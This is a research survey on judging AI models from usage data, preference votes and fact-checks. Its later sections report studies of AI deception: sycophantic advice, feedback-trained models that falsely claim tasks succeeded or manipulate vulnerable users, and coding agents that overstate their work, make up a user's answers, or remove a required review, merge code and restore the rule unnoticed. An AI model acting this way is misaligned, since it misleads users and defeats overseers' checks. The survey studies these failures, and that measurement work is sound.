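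| Download counts | Copies of a model's weights | How much anyone uses each copy |

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, whose programs send requests automatically. The developers pay the model's list price plus a small fee, and can switch models by changing one name in their code. Economists like OpenRouter's data because it covers competing models, whereas each laboratory sees only its own traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic.

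OpenRouter still handles only a small part of the market, just under 1% according to Nagle and Yue (2025) in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who chat with ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site. Programming makes up about half of the tokens that OpenRouter has sorted by use. The service is also growing unusually fast. Its paid revenue has been multiplying by 10 to 30 a year, while OpenAI's total revenue has roughly tripled and Anthropic's has grown about 4.5-fold, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A shift in usage on OpenRouter may therefore reflect who has joined as much as what existing customers prefer.

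Company figures cover the customers that OpenRouter misses, but each company chooses its own definitions. In a count of weekly users, someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who works with the model all day. Surveys can be used to compare rival suppliers, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures has used them to track business spending on AI. But respondents may not know which model they are using. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

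Downloads are the hardest figure to interpret. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of a US congressional report. But a model that a company downloads, tests for an afternoon and deletes counts as much as one that a company downloads once and uses to answer millions of customers.

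### How the unit decides the order

Suppose people give two models the same number of tasks. Model A uses 20,000 tokens per task and model B uses 5,000, but B costs ten times as much per token and has more individual users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $10 |
| Users | 50 | 200 |
| Share of tasks | 50% | 50% |
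| Share of tokens | 80% | 20% |
| Share of spending | 29% | 71% |
| Share of users | 20% | 80% |

Each developer could truthfully advertise its model as the market leader. A model's share of tokens also falls when it becomes more efficient. If B needed half as many tokens for each task, its share would fall from 20% to 11%, although its customers would get the same work done for half the price.

Real models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a set of benchmarks for which the median model needed 63 million. If customers gave Kimi K3 and the median model equal work, Kimi K3 would have 67% of their combined tokens. But running the benchmarks cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, so if customers gave those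 two models equal work, Fable would have 70% of the spending.

How far Anthropic dominated OpenRouter in early 2025 also depends on the unit of measurement. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was earning more than 80% of paid revenue. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted tokens instead in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, and found that all of Anthropic's models together peaked at about 50%.

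### Free models and cheap ones

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and inexpensive coding model, in late August 2025. It was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, and within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues saw no change in the growth of other leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which many programmers then considered the best. Most of the new model's traffic therefore seems to have been extra use that low prices and partnerships with apps had attracted.

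Extra use of one model still lowers every other model's share. A model with 20 trillion of a platform's 100 trillion tokens has a 20% share. If a free rival adds 25 trillion, that share drops to 16%, though the first model hasn't lost a single customer. In Demirer and colleagues' chart, the share of open models on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, which they attribute to xAI's popular closed models. (Their introduction puts the open share below 30% all along, so the size of the fall is uncertain.)

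Similarly, open models gained share in 2026 even though use of closed models grew. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 23% in July. Over those six months, their weekly use nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, but use of cheaper models grew even faster.

A low price can also win customers outright. Taboga cites reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. This shows that DeepSeek was good enough for Lindy at that price, but not which model Lindy would have chosen if both had cost the same.

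Introductory prices make early popularity especially hard to interpret. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, after many customers had adopted it, and DeepSeek did the same with V4 Flash in August 2026. Usage that continues after a price increase is better evidence of quality than usage before it, though some customers may stay only because switching is inconvenient.

### Defaults, contracts and habit

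Many people use a model they didn't choose. Airbnb chose Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, for an assistant that exchanges about 80,000 messages a day with guests and hosts. In a developer's own chatbot, a new release usually becomes the default at once, so most traffic moves to it before users have compared the models. The size of this default effect is unknown. A company could measure it by randomly assigning each new customer one of two equally priced models as the default, then counting how many switch away from each.

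Taboga argues that laboratories also protect their share by selling a model together with search, coding tools and technical support. He points to data from mid-2025, when closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, though open models performed about 90% as well at about an eighth of the price. Customers were evidently paying for something that benchmarks didn't measure. Usage data alone can't show whether it was better work on real tasks, which would make the higher share a sign of quality, or a familiar brand and support when the service failed.

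A company's contract with a supplier can rule out some models altogether. Demirer and colleagues also studied companies that used models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, up to June 2025. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models, so their share there was zero regardless of their quality. Banks and hospitals may also need a supplier that accepts legal liability, and a model they download and run themselves doesn't come with one.

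Habit affects usage even where customers can choose between models. In a given month, more than half of the companies on Azure used only one model. Of those that used several in June 2025, most still sent over 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the use of other models as occasional experimentation. A company that has settled on one model may not find out for months that another has become better.

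Speed and computing capacity also limit usage. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply that, among companies serving the same open model, taking twice as long to begin an answer is associated with about 9% fewer tokens. Kimi K3 was the slowest of six leading models in Taboga's comparison, at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5. Soon after the model's release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it couldn't serve them all. Usage was then limited by how many chips Moonshot had, not by demand. Refusals may also reduce a model's traffic.

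### How demand follows price and capability

To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues matched OpenRouter's weekly figures with each model's price and benchmark results. Their formula for demand is

log(s / s₀) = θk − λ log p + other factors

Here s is a model's share of tokens, s₀ is the combined share of free, minor and unidentified models, k is the model's capability on benchmarks in standard deviations, and p is its price. The other factors include the model's speed, developer and how much text it can read at once. The numbers θ and λ measure how strongly customers respond to capability and price.

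Zhang and colleagues estimated θ at 2.74 and λ at 0.69. At these values, a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation in capability roughly doubles a model's share relative to s₀, and halving its price raises that share by about 60%. The estimated price effect is probably too small, because expensive models may have merits that benchmarks miss, which would make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. If customers were really that insensitive to price, most developers could earn more by charging more.

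Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model, so that quality hardly varies. A 10% lower price went with about 12% more tokens. But OpenRouter's software often picks the seller automatically, partly by price, so some of this difference doesn't reflect customers' decisions. The figure also describes switching between sellers of one model, which is easier than switching models.

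How much usage responds to a model's capability depends on the type of work. This table uses Zhang and colleagues' estimates to show the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation difference in capability. It also shows how long a model that was among the most capable at its release takes to lose half its share of each use.

| Use | Share multiplied by | Half of share lost in |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2.1 | 9 weeks |
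| Role-play | 1.7 | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 1.6 | No measurable loss |
| Legal work | 1.5 | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 1.1 | 37 weeks |

Ranking models by their use in programming gives some information about their ability, but ranking them by use in trivia gives almost none, because the estimated effect of capability on trivia use is too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason for the difference is that programmers can run the code and see whether it works. These estimates cover April 2024 to May 2025. Since then, the effect across the whole platform has weakened somewhat as traffic has concentrated on a few leading models of similar ability.

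Most work goes to models less capable than the best one available. According to Demirer and colleagues, 90% of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025 came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, while the best model scored above 0.7. For many jobs, the extra ability apparently wasn't worth the extra cost.

### What happens when a better model appears

A leading model typically loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, even though the model itself doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the first-year loss to newer models from other companies. The developer's own newer models take most of the rest, or about a third of the total if customers prefer to stay with the same company. (The two estimates come from different calculations, so they needn't add up to the whole.)

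Market share is relative, like Arena's scores, so a model can lose share without losing sales. Among leading models still on sale a year after release, the median model had lost about 91% of its token share, but its revenue was only 8% lower. OpenRouter's paid revenue had grown about twelvefold in the meantime.

Demirer and colleagues found a different pattern when they examined individual launches. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, with little effect on other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model released the same month, seemed mainly to add to total use.

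These findings are compatible. Demirer and colleagues counted tokens for 20 days on either side of a launch, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed shares for a year. In a fast-growing market, a rival can lose no tokens in the first weeks after a launch and still lose most of its share over the following months. Neither team could assign models to customers at random, and launches come so close together that the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

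Customers also take time to switch models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers make about a third of their eventual shift in the first three weeks and two thirds in about two months. Companies have to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software before relying on it. A usage ranking from the week after a release is therefore weak evidence of how customers will eventually judge the model.

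### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). They concluded that companies were adopting the models because of their cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the best models. They also found that no open American model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

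Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen to power its assistant and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with at least $5,000 in computing and running costs. Summarising a customer complaint probably doesn't require the most capable model, and a company that does this thousands of times a day has good reason to prefer a cheap one that it can adapt to its own records.

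A ranking of developers by sales would miss nearly all of this use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Both companies run the models on computers in the United States.

The committees chose three companies as examples, so these cases can't show how common such use is across the economy. The chairmen were mainly concerned about national security. They want to discourage adoption, so they have reason to stress how widespread adoption is, but little reason to exaggerate how good the models are.

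They also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If Congress adopted that rule, these models' share of federal contract work would fall to zero regardless of their quality. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, which could also lower their share abroad regardless of quality.

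### When usage is good evidence

Switching between models is the strongest evidence of quality when little else changes. Anthropic sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price, and customers could switch without changing supplier. When Claude 4 Sonnet came out, use of the older model immediately dropped by about as much as use of the new one rose. Neither price nor brand loyalty can explain that shift. Some of it may have come from apps that changed their default model, and many customers kept using the older model, so the new one wasn't better for everyone.

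Repeat use is also more informative when the customer measures results. A company that sells a coding agent can count how often the agent's programs pass their tests, and it loses money if it picks a poor model. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab said that Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 both outperformed the older Anthropic models it had relied on and cost less. DoorDash's use of Kimi, a Chinese model, was therefore based partly on quality, though Kimi was also cheaper.

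Long use is weaker evidence when customers don't measure anything. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model's early users tended to stay while many later ones left. The early users may have found a model that suited their work unusually well, or they may have built so much around it that leaving became difficult. DoorDash estimated that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. During those months, DoorDash's usage of the old model would look the same even if the company had already found a better one.

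## Experiments on whether users can tell a correct answer from a pleasing one

Researchers test users' judgement by comparing it with something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a checked fact, a known answer or a recorded time. People who choose a wrong answer may have been unable to check it, not bothered to check it, or wanted something other than the truth. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so it matters which one an experiment has found.

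### Arena's fact-checks

In July 2026 Arena began checking the facts in answers its users had voted on. It took random samples of about 130,000 comparisons from the text ranking and 40,000 from the web search ranking. Software split each answer into individual claims and kept the objective ones that could be checked with a web search. For example, it would keep a claim about the US president's age but not one about whether the president is doing a good job.

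AI agents then searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers. It checked over 2 million claims.

| | Text | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 1.3 million | 700,000 |
| Comparisons with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims found true | 87% | 89% |

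Even with 87% of claims accurate, many answers contain a mistake. If errors fell at random, about half the answers with five claims would include at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%). The real share is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in the worst answers. Claims about law and government were the least accurate.

The models people preferred were only slightly more accurate than the others. As Arena gave accuracy more weight, most of the best-liked models lost points. OpenAI's models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. These results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so they are a poor guide to which current model is most accurate.

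In the mathematics votes that Jung and colleagues studied, people usually chose the right answer when only one was right, but in most comparisons both answers were right. Arena's voters may likewise be choosing between answers that are about equally accurate, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that they ignore errors.

Because the checkers are AI systems, they can make the same mistakes as the models they check. If a false claim appears on many websites, a model may repeat it and a search agent may confirm it. Arena argues that models increasingly check facts better than people do. That is plausible for claims with a clear source, but less so for claims on which good sources disagree. The audit also leaves out statements about the model's own work. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* gives the example of a model's statement that it ran all the tests when it ran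 none.

### How accuracy enters the score

Arena combines the fact-checks with the votes in an optional version of its ranking. For each comparison, it averages the probabilities that the claims in each answer are true. If the averages are t_A and t_B, the factual result for model A is

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

The result is 50% when the answers are equally accurate and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Arena chose the constant T so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do. It then fits one score per model by minimizing

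(1 − w) × penalty for votes + w × penalty for factual results

along with a small term that keeps the scores stable. Both penalties are the usual Bradley-Terry ones, and w is 25%.

Suppose that models A and B meet only each other. A wins 55% of the votes but averages only 35% on the factual results. Its combined win rate is

0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 35% = 50%

and the models tie. Without the fact-checks, A would have led by 35 points, about the distance from first to fifteenth place in the November text ranking.

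If only one answer makes checkable claims, as when the other is a refusal, the factual result is a tie if the claims are true overall and a win for the answer without claims if they are false overall. A model that never makes a claim therefore can't lose on accuracy. If a model refuses every request and its opponents' claims are true overall in 90% of comparisons, it ties those and wins the rest, so its factual average is 55%, better than a typical model's. But if voters choose its refusals only 15% of the time, its combined win rate is 25%, about 190 points behind an average opponent. Including votes keeps a useless model from reaching the top, as Arena intended.

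A cautious model can still gain an advantage, because an answer with two true claims beats one with nineteen true claims and a false one, though the longer answer may help more. Arena calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank models on accuracy alone.

A reader with a legal question might reasonably want accuracy to count for more than 25%, but can't change the weight. Readers also have to switch the fact-checks on, so the ranking most people see still depends on preference alone. The fact-checks differ from style control mainly because Arena looks for errors directly instead of adjusting for the presentation that might hide them.

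### Flattering advice

Whether someone behaved badly towards a friend can't be looked up, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used other people's verdicts as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that they were. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average.

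The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), had two experiments and 1,604 people. In two of the published experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to supportive or critical replies.

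The table shows the effect of support, compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. In the middle column, the researchers also varied whether they told participants that a person or an AI had written the reply.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
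| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

The gain in rated quality is large enough to affect a ranking. Judging by the margin of error, ratings in the experiment with real conflicts had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random rating of the supportive model would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. That win rate is equivalent to a lead of more than 60 points on the Elo scale. The lead might be smaller in a side-by-side vote, because seeing both replies could make the flattery easier to notice. Prolific's panel, which saw both replies, favoured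 the more flattering one much less strongly, but the differences in flattery there were probably smaller too.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the supportive models as "objective" or "fair", so many seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. A warmer tone didn't significantly change whether they thought they were right, so adjusting a ranking for tone probably wouldn't remove this kind of sycophancy.

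The experiments did not include a neutral reply, partly because people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. The ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as liking for praise. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so participants who became more confident or less willing to apologise may have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of mistaken judgement because they come with an outside verdict, though only from one American-dominated forum.

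### Training on approval

If people give higher ratings to answers that merely seem right, training on those ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

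The researchers used two training signals for the questions, one learned from Arena votes and one from people's judgements of arguments. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
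| Judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After the models were trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. Those who judged answers about a passage earned twice as much when they were right, and they used all three minutes they had. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, roughly 15 minutes of reading, so nobody could check an answer thoroughly in three. The trained models also made checking harder. One invented convincing statistics, and the other wrote hard-to-follow programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

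Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never received the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true.

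The three researchers repeated the training that used Arena votes, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the other two models. A commenter in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* said that Wen had defended the original setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

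The critique does not overturn the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such models. A model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to sound right. When both models had the passage, training on a signal from Arena votes made the answers more accurate. Preference data may therefore do little harm when whoever gives the reward can see the evidence, and much more harm when they can't.

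Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one test, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users could see only what the assistant told them, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when it admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Carroll also worked on the later critique, which accepts that training on users' feedback can reward deception.

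In another test, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use, and 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. If this raised approval by 40 percentage points among the 2%, overall approval would rise by 0.8 points. In an A/B test large enough to detect it, that rise would count as an improvement.

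Adding safety examples to the training, or using a judge model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Other AI models simulated all the users in these experiments, and the researchers wrote clues about gullibility into the vulnerable users' backgrounds, so gullible people may be harder to identify among real users. The experiments show that a small group's ratings can teach a model to deceive, but not how often this happens in products. Evidence from real users is milder but consistent with this. Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often after Han and colleagues trained it to earn heart reactions, and OpenAI thought that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

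### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI tool helps them, even in work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied this with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used it worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor.

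The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and cared about the results. They could judge the code, but they had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. Users who rate a coding tool on the time it saves have to make the same guess.

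The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. Its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to old models and to large, mature projects with high standards. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had taken part before (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time among the 47 new participants (15% less to 9% more).

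The true savings were probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, if all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 20% overall. If programmers hold back half the tasks that AI helps with, the trial measures a saving of only 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away others.

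METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for data that few people will look at.

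Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value in two or more answers. METR could inspect the finished work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better at judging their own work, or the trial may only have made them sceptical.

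A newer design removes both the guess and the need to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to do the same task, making a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

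Fable 5 had been only 2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 (High) in Arena's text votes in early September. The pilot covered a single task, so it can't show that Fable 5 saves nearly half the time on other work. But it shows that two models with almost equal vote scores can differ greatly in what people achieve with them.

### Why people choose wrong answers

The clearest evidence that people sometimes can't check an answer comes from Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had money at stake and used all the time allowed. Users of the booking assistant had a harder task because they couldn't see the record of the booking, and more effort wouldn't have helped.

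There is also evidence that people don't check the facts in the answers they rate. In Arena's early tests, experts who looked up facts caught errors that ordinary voters had missed. Some voters might have caught them too with more time or a reason to care. Expecting everyone to check would be unreasonable, since checking five claims in each of two answers could take more time than the question justifies.

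Users can reasonably value things other than correctness. A reader may prefer a detailed answer with a small error to a short one with none, and someone in distress may want sympathy before advice. It is harder to tell whether the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were making a mistake. They rated agreement highly, but many also believed that it was impartial. Some might have rated it lower if they had known that the model would have supported almost anyone.

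Arena could separate the causes by using its checked claims in an experiment that randomly divides voters into three groups, all comparing the same answers. The first group would vote as usual, the second would earn a bonus for choosing the more accurate answer, and the third would see the fact-checks before voting as usual. Suppose the groups chose the more accurate answer 60%, 66% and 85% of the time. The 6-point gain from the bonus would suggest that some voters hadn't been trying to find the accurate answer, because they didn't bother or wanted something else. The 25-point gain from the fact-checks would suggest that many couldn't identify it themselves or found checking too much work. Those who still chose the less accurate answer after seeing the fact-checks would mostly have wanted something else or distrusted the checkers. Giving a fourth group both the bonus and the fact-checks would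 help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Whether the gap grows as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for users to notice. Suppose an old model is wrong in 20% of its answers and users notice 60% of the errors. Its successor is wrong in 5%, but users notice only 20% of the errors.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20% | 5% |
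| Errors users notice | 12% | 1% |
| Errors users miss | 8% | 4% |

Users are better off with the new model because they accept half as many wrong answers. But total errors have fallen only to a quarter of their earlier number, while the errors users notice have fallen to a twelfth. Anyone who measures accuracy by complaints would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. Complaints would also hardly change if a later version made twice as many of the errors that users miss.

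Arena's audit gives some support to the idea that popularity and accuracy are diverging. The preference scores of nearly every developer's models had risen over time, but only OpenAI's main models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, which were more than a year old. Developers may have improved other qualities that voters like, so this doesn't prove that voters had become worse at spotting errors.

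The gap is more likely to grow for a legal argument or a medical prognosis, where the consequences may take years to appear. It need not grow where the result is easy to see, as when a program crashes or runs twice as fast.

Models can also help people check other models' work, as Arena's search agents do. Users then depend on the checker instead of their own judgement and need some way to tell whether it is right. Researchers can test the checker on a sample of claims that people can eventually verify. If no person can verify the work, they would have to rely on agreement between checkers, which may share the same mistakes.

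No published experiment has followed the same kind of users through several generations of models. Researchers could do this by keeping a set of questions with known answers and measuring each year how often people choose the right reply when only one is right. Jung and colleagues' figure of 74%, for mathematics questions in 2025, could be the baseline. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study of coding tools that had measured both believed and actual productivity in the same group, its own trial from early 2025.

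## Searching real conversations for misconduct

Users can't report a fault they never notice, but the record of their session may still contain evidence of it. For example, if an agent claims to have run a test and the record contains no test, the claim is false even if the user believed it. Researchers can therefore search records of real use without relying on users' judgments. They define a kind of misconduct, have a person or an AI model read each session, and count the sessions that fit the definition.

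### The Arena Alignment Index

The Alignment Index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. According to IT之家, it covers three kinds of misconduct. The last column of the table lists ways a user might discover each kind.

| Misconduct | Example | How a user might discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | Deleting a file without permission | Looking for the file |
| False attribution | Crediting a statement to the wrong source | Opening the source |
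| Deceptive completion | Claiming to have run a check | Running the check again |

Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and a Claude Fable model was ninth. Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers, and found that newer generations did better than older ones.

The order is different when users rank the models by preference. In November, no OpenAI model was in the top 15 of Arena's text ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led the Coding Index that month, and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) was 13th. The comparison is rough because the rankings come from different months and may include different versions of the models. Still, it suggests that the models people like best aren't necessarily the best behaved.

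Arena assigns models to agent sessions at random, so models that were available at the same time should have received similar tasks. But because of random variation, the index can't reliably rank models with similar misconduct rates. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300, which is just enough to detect a difference between misconduct in 3% and 4% of sessions, but not between 3% and 3.5%.

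Longer sessions give a model more chances to misbehave. If the chance is 0.2% per turn, about 1% of 5-turn sessions and nearly 10% of 50-turn sessions will contain misconduct. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because the model affects how long people keep working with it. A good agent that people trust with one job after another could have a worse record per session than a poor one they abandon after two turns. Counting misconduct per turn would correct for this but, like Arena's Bash Reliability score, would favour an agent that splits its work into more steps.

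The rates also depend on what the agent gets the chance to do. It can misquote a web page only if it has found one, and Arena reported that 27% of Agent Mode sessions in one week included a web search. If all false attributions came from those sessions, a rate of 1% across all sessions would be a rate of nearly 4% in sessions with a search. The higher figure would be more relevant to someone who uses agents mainly for research.

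Arena introduced the index on the day it announced its $200 million funding round, and said it measures how well models act in line with human intent. The three kinds of misconduct are only some of the ways a model can fail to do that. Following a user's intent also isn't always safe, since some users intend fraud.

### Overselling and evasion in coding sessions

In August 2026, researchers searched 8,600 coding-agent sessions from a public collection and from their own work. They found severe overselling, in which the agent gave the user a false picture of what it had done or checked, in 1.8% of sessions, and severe cases of an agent weakening or avoiding a check on its own work in 1.9%. They called a case severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use.

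In one planning session, an agent tried to ask the user 16 questions through a broken tool, and every reply came back empty. The agent made up the user's answers and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user discovered this only because they knew nobody had asked them anything.

Another project required a reviewer's approval before new code could be merged into the main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its code and then restored the requirement. It had told the user only that the automatic tests had passed and that it was merging the code, so the user had little chance of noticing.

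The researchers warned that these results can't reliably rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. For example, two models might each skip 10% of required reviews. If 40% of model A's sessions require a review but only 10% of model B's do, A will skip a review in 4% of its sessions and B in 1%, so A will look four times as bad even though both skip required reviews at the same rate.

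One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about reviews. If that user contributed only a small part of the sessions, the rate among everyone else would be about 1%. A fairer comparison would give every model the same tasks or assign the models at random.

It can also be unclear whether an agent had permission. In one session, the agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main version, and the user simply asked for more changes. The user may have been happy to skip the usual process, or may not have realised what the agent had done.

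### False alarms and missed cases

When misconduct is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly distort the count. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sessions contain severe misconduct, and a judge model flags 90% of these and 1% of the other sessions. It flags 180 real cases and 98 false ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong and the measured rate is 2.8% instead of 2%.

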